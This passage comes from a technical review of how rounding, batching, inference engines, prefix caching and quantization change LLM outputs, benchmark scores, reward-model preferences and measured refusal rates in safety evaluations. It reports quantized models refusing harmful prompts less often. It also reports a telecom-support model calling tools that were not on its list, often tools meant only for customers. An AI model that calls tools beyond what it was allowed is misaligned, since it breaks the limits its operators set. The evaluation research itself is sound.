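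Reasoning models write much more than this before they answer. Yuan and colleagues tested two of them, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and two ordinary chat models with a limit of 2,048. They used vLLM with greedy decoding and ran every problem in bf16, fp16 and fp32. At each precision they used 12 setups, one for each combination of GPU type (A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives their results for MATH500. A problem counts as having different texts if its 12 responses are not all identical.

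| Model | Problems with different texts: bf16 / fp16 / fp32 | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points: bf16 / fp16 / fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.6% / 86.0% / 5.8% | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% / 87.8% / 6.0% | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% / 37.6% / 1.8% | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% / 36.0% / 9.2% | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |

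In bf16, the reasoning models almost never gave the same text in all 12 setups, and the texts diverged early. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the first difference came after an average of 65 tokens in bf16, 395 in fp16 and 1,826 in fp32. Accuracy still varied by only about a point, because most of the differing texts received the same grade.

Accuracy varied much more on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The same DeepSeek model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 bf16 setups. On the six setups that used A100 GPUs, it solved between 11 and 16 problems in bf16, and 13 every time in fp32.

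The lengths of its responses also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens for a typical AIME problem in bf16, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Repetition may be part of the reason, since Pape and colleagues note that greedy decoding can make this DeepSeek model repeat itself. If a rounding error determines whether a response finishes or loops until the token limit, it could change the length by many thousands of tokens and turn a right answer into no answer.

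### Is any batch size or GPU safer?

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied between setups over the opening stretch of each response, where every setup had chosen the same tokens. For the DeepSeek model on MATH500 in bf16, the standard deviation was 0.0038 at batch size 8 and 0.0034 at batch size 32. It was 0.0039 on A100s and 0.0036 on L40S GPUs. Switching from bf16 to fp16 cut it to about 0.0005, so the number format mattered far more than the batch size or the type of GPU.

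Using four GPUs instead of two often increased the variation on L40S GPUs but often reduced it on A100s. Yuan and colleagues found no clear trend in accuracy for any of these settings, so an evaluator probably can't avoid the problem by choosing a particular batch size.

Averaging over several responses makes scores much more stable. On the six A100 setups, the DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy in bf16 had a standard deviation of 5.4 points with one greedy response per problem. With random sampling, the standard deviation fell to 1.7 points with 16 responses per problem and 0.4 with 64. At 64 responses, accuracy varied slightly more in fp32 (0.7 points) than in bf16, so the remaining variation probably came from random sampling. The single greedy response gave the least stable score of the three, although researchers often choose greedy decoding because they expect it to be reproducible.

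### When only the engine changes

Pape and colleagues held batch size and GPU count fixed and changed the inference engine. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in the transformers library and in five serving engines: vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy, llama.cpp and Ollama. The four benchmarks covered mathematics, science, factual recall and programming. They configured every engine to match their reference setup in transformers and process one request at a time.

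Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between the best and worst engine ranged from 0.09 to 16.6 percentage points, with a median of about 3.3. Pape and colleagues ran each configuration 12 times, and on most of the mathematics, science and programming tests an engine returned the same score every time. Repeating an evaluation on one engine can therefore be misleading, because consistent results may still differ from those of another engine.

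Rounding accounts for very little of the 16.6-point gap between the DeepSeek 7B model's GSM8K scores in transformers and Ollama. The gap comes mainly from Ollama's repetition penalty and extra start marker. LMDeploy also added a start marker, and removing it raised the model's score there from 73.5% to 78.2%. With that correction, the model scores between 78.2% and 78.5% in transformers and every serving engine except Ollama, a difference of about three questions out of 1,319.

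Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern. It scored about ten points lower in Ollama than in the best engine, and removing the start marker recovered 8.3 of those points.

Numerical differences had larger effects on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Turning off prefix caching in Ollama raised the DeepSeek model's score by seven questions (3.5 points), while doing the same in llama.cpp lowered it by one question.

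Exact ties between tokens also affected scores. When two tokens tie for the highest logit in fp16, transformers always picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy's kernel picks whichever one its parallel threads happen to return. Making LMDeploy use transformers' rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by seven questions and barely changed its GSM8K score.

In 19 of 20 comparisons, the models ranked in the same order with the other engines as with transformers. In the exception, Qwen3 4B was five GPQA questions ahead of the DeepSeek model with transformers and one question behind with LMDeploy. We expect such reversals mainly between models with similar scores, but those are also the comparisons in which people care most about a few points.

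Readers often can't check a paper for any of this. Of the 9,018 papers surveyed by Pape and colleagues, 75% linked to code or a project page. Only 3,860, or 43% of all the papers, linked to a GitHub repository with a file describing the software environment, and such files don't always specify exact versions. These counts are approximate because the researchers classified the papers with a language model and checked samples by hand.

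### How far apart are the probabilities?

A numerical difference shows up in graded answers only if it changes a token. Researchers can measure the difference more directly by comparing the paired serving and training engines used in reinforcement learning.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM with FSDP, a system for training a model across many GPUs, using a 32-billion-parameter model. vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 where FSDP gave them 0. Their later lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2026), reports a largest gap of 1.0 for that model and about 0.4 for a model with half a billion parameters. These are the most extreme values among a great many tokens, and the average gap is far smaller, about 1% of a token's probability in the *Relax* paper's bf16 measurement.

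Rounding the final logits can't produce a gap of that size. Suppose two tokens share nearly all the probability. For one of them to go from 99% to 1%, the difference between their logits has to change by

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 9.2.$$

For logits between 16 and 32, this is more than 70 times the gap between adjacent bf16 values. Either small errors grew enormously in the earlier layers, or the two engines were doing slightly different calculations.

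Some evidence supports the second explanation. At the time, vLLM didn't return the probabilities it sampled from, which include adjustments such as temperature. Yao and colleagues changed vLLM to return those probabilities and also raised the precision of its final layer. They report that the gap shrank but didn't close. They also found that the largest gap was bigger when the two engines differed more in how they split the model across chips, as we would expect if the order of addition matters. The largest gap was also bigger for longer responses, but this is weaker evidence because a longer response has more chances to contain an extreme value.

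Qi and colleagues measured the gap for whole responses. The probability of a response $y$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gaps in log-probability add up. If $\mu$ is the serving engine's probability and $\pi$ is the training engine's,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Gaps between two engines' log-probabilities for each token partly cancel if they fall randomly in both directions. If each gap is about 0.01, their sum over 10,000 tokens will typically be around 1, so the engines' probabilities for the whole response will differ by a factor of about 2.7. If every gap were 0.01 in the same direction, the sum would be 100. When Qi and colleagues ran this comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the mismatch in bf16 grew with the length of the response. The mismatch in fp16 was about 24 times smaller.

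Qi and colleagues conclude that low precision is the root cause of the mismatch. In one of their experiments, training in bf16 became fully stable when they raised only the serving engine to fp32, though generating text took nearly three times as long. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats the mismatch as an optimization problem that a better learning-rate schedule can fix. Both accounts could be partly right. Rounding may cause the initial mismatch and training may then increase it, which fits Qi and colleagues' observation that the mismatch grew before their unstable runs collapsed. Evaluations don't update the weights, so only the initial mismatch affects them. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the largest initial mismatch for a single token was 0.9 in one training system and 1.0 in another.

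### Why do the studies report such different sizes?

Rane found that 29% of texts changed when the requests were reordered, while Yuan and colleagues found that 90% of MATH500 problems had differing texts even for an ordinary chat model. Part of the difference comes from how they counted. Rane compared runs two at a time, and Yuan and colleagues counted a problem if any of 12 responses differed. Suppose that each run has a 15% chance of departing from a common text, and that no two runs depart in the same way. Then two runs will differ on

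$$1 - 0.85^2 \approx 28\%$$

of problems, while at least one of 12 runs will depart on

$$1 - 0.85^{12} \approx 86\%.$$

The same behaviour can produce either headline result. Real problems vary in how easily their texts split, so this calculation probably exaggerates the effect of counting. The longer mathematics responses must explain some of the rest.

Scores require a different conversion. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the grades flips between two runs on $N$ items, and each flip is equally likely to go either way. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about

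$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}.$$

With Rane's 3,380 items and a flip rate of 1.72%, random flips would typically change accuracy by 0.23 percentage points, which explains why accuracy looked steady. On the 30 AIME problems, a flip rate of 20% would typically change it by about 8 points. The large AIME swings therefore reflect the small number of problems as well as the long responses.

Both studies used MATH500, so we can also compare them by using the formula to estimate flip rates from standard deviations. If the 12 setups differ only by chance, the standard deviation of 0.83 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct implies that about 7% of grades flip between any two setups. Rane's reordered runs flipped about 6% of the MATH500 grades. The two studies seem to have measured similar amounts of noise, though the models and hardware were different and the estimate is rough. For the two reasoning models, the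 same calculation gives about 11% and 25%.

Hidden defaults don't fit this formula, because they push many answers in the same direction. Pape and colleagues report that the DeepSeek model gave different answers in Ollama and transformers on 27% of GSM8K questions. Even if every one of those differences had flipped a grade at random, the scores would typically have differed by only about 1.4 points, but the actual gap was 16.6. When a gap is many times larger than random flips would produce, rounding is an unlikely cause, and an evaluator should first look for a changed prompt or sampling setting.

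## What does quantization add to rounding noise?

A model running in bf16 already rounds its numbers, and quantization rounds them more coarsely. Rounding the weights gives every request the same error, while rounding the activations as the model runs can magnify the tiny differences that batching and caching cause.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. It lays out grid points a step $s$ apart and moves each value $a$ to the closest one:

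$$Q_s(a) = s\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(a/s),\,-M,\,M\big).$$

The engine stores only the integer and multiplies it by $s$ to recover an approximate value. $M$ is the largest integer the format allows, typically 127 in int8 and 7 in a symmetric 4-bit format. The clip function caps anything beyond it. Engineers often set $s$ to the largest absolute value divided by $M$, so that no value is clipped and rounding changes each value by at most $s/2$.

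Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.14. In 4 bits the step is 0.14/7 = 0.02, so a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.04 and a weight of 0.009 becomes 0. In int8 the step is about 0.0011, and the same two weights become roughly 0.0331 and 0.0088. Small values have the largest relative errors because the step is the same size everywhere. In bf16 the step shrinks near zero, which keeps the error below about 0.4% of almost any value.

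4-bit methods often give each group of about 128 weights its own scale, because a smaller group usually has a smaller maximum and therefore a finer step. Some methods also choose the levels or the rounding more carefully. For example, NF4 spaces its 4-bit levels unevenly, and GPTQ uses sample text to choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original.

### Weights, activations and the KV cache

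Weight-only quantization happens once, before deployment. The activations stay in 16 bits, and the kernel usually converts the weights back to 16 bits just before multiplying. Decoding gets faster because the chip has less data to read.

Activation quantization also rounds the values that pass through the model, which lets the chip multiply 8-bit numbers directly. These values depend on the prompt, so the engine needs a way to choose their scale. It can use a static scale, set from sample data and fixed after deployment, or a dynamic scale, calculated from the activations it is processing.

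KV-cache quantization rounds keys and values as the engine writes them to the cache. Attention for every later token then uses the rounded copies, and this can change graded answers even with batch-invariant kernels, as Rane found with an fp8 cache.

Activations are harder to round than weights because of outliers. In many large language models, a few entries of the activation vectors are tens of times larger than the rest, and one such outlier can set the rounding step for every value that shares its scale. If most activations lie between −1 and 1 but one is 60, the int8 step is 60/127, or about 0.47. A value of 0.2 then becomes 0, and a value of 0.3 becomes 0.47. Without the outlier, the step would be about 0.008.

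Engineers can protect ordinary values from outliers by letting fewer values share a scale. A per-tensor scale covers all the activations entering an operation, which may include tokens from several users. A per-token scale covers only one token, so an outlier in that token can't affect the others. *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports that most engines built for language models use per-token scales for int8. However, vLLM uses a per-tensor scale by default when an operator asks it to quantize a model to fp8 at launch. The dynamic quantization tools in PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, two general-purpose frameworks, also use one by default.

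### How one request can change another's rounding

With a dynamic per-tensor scale, the contents of one request can affect another's result. Suppose an int8 server computes one scale for a whole batch, and the largest activation in the batch is 2.54. The step is 2.54/127 = 0.02, and the server stores an activation of 0.34 as exactly 0.34. Then another user's request joins the batch and raises the maximum to 12.7. The step becomes 0.1, and the server stores the same activation as 0.3.

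Ordinary batching effects depend on the number and arrangement of requests, but this one also depends on the neighbour's text. Fixing the order of addition doesn't prevent it, because the maximum is the same in any order.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) measured the effect in small text classifiers. Each test kept the target text and the batch shape fixed and swapped the other texts in the batch. The table shows the largest changes found across 64 target texts.

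| Change in the target's result | fp32 | int8, scale from the batch | int8, fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit change, classifier based on GPT-2 | 0 | 0.774 | 0 |
| Largest logit change, classifier based on BERT | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Labels changed | 0 | up to 2 of 64 | 0 |

Fixing the scale removed the effect, and the results then matched bit for bit. Kasa and colleagues also reproduced the effect by simulating the quantization and varying only the source of the scale. The effect grew with batch size. With the GPT-2 classifiers, labels changed in 8 of 384 comparisons at a batch size of 8 and in 14 of 384 at a batch size of 256, where one logit moved by 1.32.

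These GPT-2 classifiers add up a score for every token to calculate how likely the whole text is under each label, so errors can accumulate. The BERT classifiers produce a single result, which changed much less. Language models are structured differently from both, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them, but Foerster and colleagues detected the dependence there too.

A classifier's score can also change without changing its label. When Kasa and colleagues ran a BERT classifier on two Android phones, swapping the other seven texts in a batch changed the probabilities for all 64 target texts but none of their labels. Such changes could still affect a content filter that blocks anything above a set probability.

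The largest effect in this study came from padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, not from quantization. Padding changed about 20% of the labels from the GPT-2 classifiers. The filler went on the left, which shifted every real token to a new numbered position, and GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position. Left padding changed none of 29,463 labels from a Qwen3 model, because that model encodes only the distances between tokens. An evaluator who grades responses with an older classifier should check its padding before attributing changed labels to its number format.

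### Why caching matters more with quantized weights

Batch-wide scales are one way quantization can make a model more sensitive to the conditions it runs under. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports another, which occurs even when a server handles one request at a time.

The researchers ran 80 episodes from a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns. An episode took about ten requests, and each request resent the whole conversation, so prefix caching could reuse most of every prompt. They ran each episode with and without this reuse and changed nothing else. They used greedy decoding and a batch size of one, and stored the KV cache in 16 bits even when the weights used fewer.

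With prefix reuse turned off, the researchers repeated all 80 episodes in ten configurations, covering two engines and several weight formats. Each repeat matched the original run in every token and log-probability. Any difference that appeared with prefix reuse turned on therefore had to come from the cache.

They then measured how often prefix reuse changed what the model did. For Qwen2.5-7B on the llama.cpp engine, they ran the episodes in ten random orders, because an episode can reuse cached text from the one before it. The last column gives the typical change in the top token's lead over the runner-up, measured in a single order.

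| Weights | Episodes that changed with prefix reuse | Median change in the lead, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.14 |

The larger errors from quantization explain most of this rise. The typical error grew about fivefold, while the share of near-ties (tokens with a lead below 0.1) stayed at 0.5% to 0.6% in every format.

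Those larger errors could have come from the rounded weights or from the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses with them. To separate the two, the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, which kept the rounded values almost exactly but made llama.cpp use its ordinary 16-bit kernels. Over four orders, prefix reuse changed 33.4% of the converted model's episodes, compared with 37.5% for the original 16-bit model and 81.9% for the 4-bit one, so most of the amplification came from the arithmetic.

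The kernels for quantized weights also round the activations to 8 bits, which the weight format's name doesn't indicate. If the rounding step is 0.02, then 0.3299 becomes 0.32 and 0.3301 becomes 0.34, so a difference of 0.0002 grows a hundredfold. llama.cpp also uses one kernel for passes of up to eight tokens and another for longer passes, and prefix reuse changes which kernel processes a given token. The experiment did not isolate each factor's contribution. The 16-bit kernels also vary with the number of tokens, but they don't round activations to 8 bits.

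Rounding the weights changed what the model wrote but did not noticeably change how sensitive it was to caching. Even without prefix reuse, the converted model's output differed from the original 16-bit model's in 77 of 80 episodes.

Repeating an evaluation on the same server can also give different results. llama.cpp has a second cache that stores whole conversations. With 4-bit weights and prefix reuse on, two consecutive runs of the same workload differed in 31 of 80 episodes when this cache was enabled and in 1 of 80 when it was disabled. The results repeated exactly when the researchers restored the cache to a known state before each request, so the variation came from earlier requests that an evaluator might not know about.

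On GSM8K problems, prefix reuse changed 3.5% of the generated texts with 16-bit weights and between 41.5% and 48% with quantized ones, but these changes had little effect on average accuracy. Across 1,300 comparisons, only 20 answers switched between right and wrong. Prefix reuse helped in 13 of those cases and hurt in 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

All the tests of quantized weights used llama.cpp, so other engines may not amplify the noise in the same way. Even with unquantized bf16 weights, vLLM changed 62.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's episodes.

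### Which decisions do low-bit models change?

Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often a model's top token changes after compression. The study compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals, giving both the same text so that an early change couldn't affect later ones. If $p$ and $q$ are the original's and the copy's probabilities for the next token, the total variation between them is

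$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|,$$

which is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The share of top tokens that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. If a quantized copy moves 3% of the probability on average, we should expect about 3% of its top tokens to change.

The same study helps show how much coarser 4-bit weights are than ordinary rounding. Rounding weights to 4 bits typically gave a KL divergence of about 0.11, while Ma and colleagues measured about 0.00064 between two engines running a model without experts. Within one model, the number of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so these figures would imply about 13 times as many changed tokens with 4-bit weights. This is only a rough guide because the studies used different models and texts.

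The changes are concentrated in close decisions, as Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found with reward models. A reward model scores responses, often to train another model or to choose the best of several answers. Given two responses, it prefers the one with the higher score, and the difference between the scores is its margin $m$. If quantization adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the margin, the preference should flip with probability

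$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives a 16% chance of a flip when the margin equals $\sigma$ and about 2% when it is twice as large.

Shewale and colleagues tested eight reward models with several 4-bit methods. Between 89% and 100% of the flips occurred where the original margin was below $2\sigma$. The formula predicted somewhat too many flips for every reward model but far too few for one language model acting as a judge, which flipped 37.6% of its verdicts instead of the predicted 23.6%.

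Small reward models were the most fragile because more of their margins were close in size to the noise. Under NF4 quantization, a 0.6-billion-parameter model's preferences flipped on 6.8% of the pairs in a standard benchmark, compared with 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

As with Rane's fp8 cache, these flips can cancel out. NF4 changed a 1-billion-parameter model's preference on 119 of 2,985 pairs. Of these changes, 60 were from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

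Eight-bit weights have a much smaller effect. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that 8-bit versions of three small models matched the bf16 originals on about 99% of 307,900 decisions. Between 948 and 1,240 answers changed in each direction, and accuracy shifted by at most 0.018 points.

### When do the errors favour one direction?

If an evaluator runs an unchanged model twice with the requests in different random orders, the two runs are interchangeable. A flip from refusal to compliance is therefore as likely as the reverse, and the differences average out over repeated runs. A quantized model and its original are not interchangeable, so their differences may not average out.

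A simplified example shows how the errors can line up. Suppose a model's next token will begin either a refusal or an answer, and the refusal token leads by $g = w^\top x$, where $x$ is the final activation vector and $w$ is the difference between the two tokens' weights. Quantization changes $w$ to $w+\delta$, and the lead becomes

$$g' = w^\top x + \delta^\top x.$$

The error $\delta$ is the same for every prompt. If the prompts in an evaluation resemble each other, their activations probably share a common part $u$, which shifts every lead by $\delta^\top u$. A shift of −0.3 would turn refusals into answers on prompts where refusal led by less than 0.3, unless the rest of the error offset it. Repeating the test wouldn't average out this shift. We can't predict from the formula whether it will favour refusals or answers.

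Errors can also shift the total in one direction, because a model that is usually right has more right answers that can flip than wrong ones. In one of Shewale and colleagues' tests, quantization flipped 16% of the close comparisons that a reward model had originally judged correctly and 31% of those it had judged wrongly. If 80 of 100 close comparisons were originally right, these rates would turn about 13 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, even though each wrong answer was more likely to flip.

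Quantization may also shrink the top token's lead over other tokens. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that, in models that predict many tokens at once, the lead over the strongest competitor shrank to 0.74 of its original size. *HiFA4* (2026) reports narrower leads after direct 4-bit quantization of attention, even on questions that the model still answered correctly. If the lead only shrinks, greedy decoding still picks the same token. But at temperature 1, shrinking a logit lead from 1 to 0.74 cuts the top token's odds against its competitor from 2.7 to 2.1, so random sampling will pick the competitor more often.

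Almeida Felicio found no general tendency for compression to push close decisions towards a flip. In the median case, it reduced the lead 50.4% of the time and increased it otherwise. This is compatible with shrinkage, because shrinking a lead of 0.1 by a quarter removes only 0.025, which other errors can easily outweigh.

Whether quantization flips a model's choices towards right or wrong answers can depend on both the model and the quantization method. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models mathematics problems with one correct solution and three wrong ones written to be persuasive. Rounding four of the smaller models to 4 bits with round-to-nearest caused 146 flips towards a wrong solution and 54 towards the right one. Quantizing models from another family with NF4 caused 13 flips towards a wrong solution and 41 towards the right one.

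Some failures do increase consistently. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a model's rate of biased answers rose from 4.2% to 7.8% as it was compressed down to one bit, and that the rate was higher at one bit than at four in all eight languages tested. When the model reasoned before answering, the rate rose only from 2.3% to 3.0%.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found a larger shift in a simulated telecom support task. The 16-bit version of Gemma-4-31B often called tools that weren't on its list, usually ones that only the customer could use. These invalid calls made up 19.5% of its tool calls at 16 bits and 38.3% at 4 bits. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit model's invalid calls named a tool that the 16-bit model had never tried. This error barely increased in models that rarely made it at 16 bits. A plausible explanation is that when a model sometimes gets a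 call wrong, it already rates the right and wrong options almost equally, so quantization can easily change which one it picks.

The final benchmark score fell only from 66.7% for the 16-bit version to 65.4% for the 4-bit version, because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per episode and the model usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores with a limit of two failed calls, the gap grew to 16.7 points.

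## Do these shifts change the results of safety evaluations?

Most of the flips described so far were in mathematics, exam questions and tool calls, but refusals could be sensitive too. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites earlier research showing that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, and suggests that any error as large as 4-bit rounding might therefore change whether the model refuses. Refusals also have no answer key, so evaluators have to classify each response using a keyword list, a second model or a human judge, and the classification may change when only the wording has changed.

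### Does batching make a model refuse less often?

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of batching and refusals. All four used greedy decoding and compared a model's responses to the same prompts under different serving conditions.

Kadadekar first tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions served as a control, because random noise should change the labels on both kinds of prompt about equally often. Batching changed 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts and 0.14% of those on control questions. In a smaller replication, on a set of prompts enriched for such changes, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

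Batching seemed to change refusals more often than answers to capability questions, but a program had labelled the responses. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as refusals the program missed because the model had reworded them. Correcting for these errors lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for capability questions, so the scoring program may have created most of the original gap. Only one person reviewed the responses, and a second reviewer might have reached a somewhat different number.

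The gap also disappeared when Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and a model's type of safety training did not predict this share. The best predictor was how often the model's text changed at all, which had a correlation of 0.91 with this share. Some correlation is expected because a label can change only if the text does, but comparing the text gives evaluators a simple way to find models whose safety labels are likely to change, without using a judge.

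In these 15 models, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. Batch size could shift answers in a consistent direction, because a batch of one and a batch of 32 can use different kernels. Such an uneven split would be extremely unlikely if each change were an independent coin toss, but the changes probably weren't independent, since the answer to one fragile prompt could flip at several batch sizes. The labels also came from a pattern-matching program and weren't corrected by hand. The original three models leaned the other way, with 26 changes towards unsafe answers and 18 towards safe ones, so batching doesn't seem to push models in general towards either refusal or compliance.

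### Do the other requests in the batch matter?

On a busy server, a harmful request may share its batch with other people's requests. Kadadekar tested whether the content of those requests matters by varying what accompanied each prompt in a batch of eight. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the test could only detect a change of about 4.7 percentage points or more, roughly 30 times the corrected flip rate in the three-model study. The result makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

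Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which would dilute any real effect. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers, but this is a small number of changes, and Kadadekar doesn't consider the imbalance a good enough reason to start separating requests by content.

The last of the four studies tested whether the kernels caused the label changes. Kadadekar took 55 cases whose labels had changed in the three-model study and reran them in vLLM on an H100. With the standard kernels, 22 of the labels flipped again, all of them on safety prompts. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels flipped and no texts changed. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the 22 flips. We can't estimate how common such flips are from this test, because Kadadekar selected only cases whose labels had changed before.

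For most of these models, batching would barely affect a refusal rate. On 500 harmful prompts, a flip rate of 0.16% amounts to less than one changed result. The most fragile model's rate of 2.39% amounts to about 12, and if those flips were in random directions, they would typically move the refusal rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The models were small, though, and none of the tests covered random sampling or models split across several chips. Kadadekar reports that quantization had much larger effects than batching on the same stack, and recommends testing quantization first.

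### How a judge's errors can look like an effect of quantization

If a quantized model's refusal rate falls, the model may be refusing less, or the judge may be missing more of its refusals. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, separate these two possibilities with a simple formula:

$$\Delta_{\text{meas}} = \Delta_{\text{true}} + \Delta_{\text{inst}}.$$

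Here $\Delta_{\text{meas}}$ is the measured change in a score, $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ is the real change in behaviour, and $\Delta_{\text{inst}}$ is the change in the error of the measuring instrument, such as a keyword detector.

For refusals, Abbas and colleagues work out what that last term contains. Let $\pi$ be the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of real refusals that the detector recognizes, and $c$ the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. The detector then reports a refusal rate of

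$$m = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi).$$

Write $f$ for the fp16 model, $q$ for the quantized one, and $\Delta$ for the change from the first to the second. The measured change is then

$$\Delta m = (s_f+c_f-1)\,\Delta\pi + \pi_q\,\Delta s - (1-\pi_q)\,\Delta c.$$

Suppose a detector never flags a non-refusal but catches only 80% of real refusals, at every numerical precision. If the true refusal rate falls by 5 points, the measured rate falls by 4. A constant error like this makes an effect look smaller, but it can't create or reverse one, as long as the detector is better than chance.

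Suppose the true refusal rate is 60% both before and after quantization, but the quantized model words its refusals a little differently. If the detector recognizes 90% of the original model's refusals and 80% of the quantized model's, the reported rate falls from 54% to 48%. An evaluator would mistake this 6-point drop for a loss of safety.

### How much of the lost refusal is harmful?

Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They ran each one in fp16, in LLM.int8() (an 8-bit method that rounds both weights and activations) and in the 4-bit format NF4. They gave each version the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark.

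The study's original keyword detector looked for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of each response, so it missed refusals that came after a long preamble. It also missed refusals from a family of models that used curly apostrophes. Two people labelled a sample of responses chosen to include many such failures, and the detector found only a third of the refusals in it. A corrected version, which handled both kinds of apostrophe and read the whole response, found 80% of them.

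Abbas and colleagues then estimated the true rates of refusals and harmful responses. They sorted all the responses into four groups based on the outputs of the corrected detector and Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. They used the human labels to calculate what share of each group were really refusals and what share were harmful, then multiplied these shares by the group's size at each precision to get the rates. As a further check, they ran another classifier, WildGuard.

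| Way of measuring | Change in refusals at 4 bits, in points | Change in harmful responses at 4 bits, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected keyword detector | −4.7 | not measured |
| WildGuard | −4.2 | +3.9 |
| Estimate from human labels | −3.6 | +2.6 |

All three methods show that 4-bit quantization reduced refusals. But counting every lost refusal as a harmful answer would give a 4.7-point rise in harmful answers instead of 2.6. According to the human labels, about 1.0 point of the difference comes from responses that neither refused nor gave harmful help, and about 1.1 points come from detector errors.

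The 2.6-point rise is less certain than its confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.5 suggests, because the calculation assumes that a response in a given group is equally likely to be harmful at either precision. This is a version of the assumption that Abbas and colleagues set out to question. If the true share of harmful responses in every group were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, there would be no rise. The study's human labels are too few to rule this out, as they are compatible with any difference from −23 to +31 points. The two annotators also agreed only moderately before they resolved their disagreements.

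Individual models also differed widely from the average. According to the corrected detector, refusals fell significantly in four of the eight models and rose significantly in none. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell 18.5 points, while that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused nearly every harmful prompt in fp16, fell only 0.8. On safe prompts that sound dangerous, the average refusal rate hardly changed, going from 18.6% to 19.1%, but Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate rose 22.4 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell 15.2.

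### An effect whose direction depends on the scoring rule

Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, but the evaluator still has to choose how to read the model's answer. In HaluEval, a model chooses between a correct answer and a hallucinated one. With cloze scoring, the evaluator appends each answer to the question separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. With lettered scoring, the prompt includes both answers, labelled A and B, and the model picks a letter. Abbas and colleagues scored the same 2,000 items in several ways and found four different effects of 4-bit quantization on SmolLM2-1.7B.

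| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy at 4 bits, in points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, average log-probability per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, total log-probability | +0.8 |
| Lettered, correct answer always first | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 |

All of these changes except the +0.8 are statistically significant. Depending on the rule, an evaluator could conclude that quantization made the model better at rejecting hallucinations, made it worse, or had no effect.

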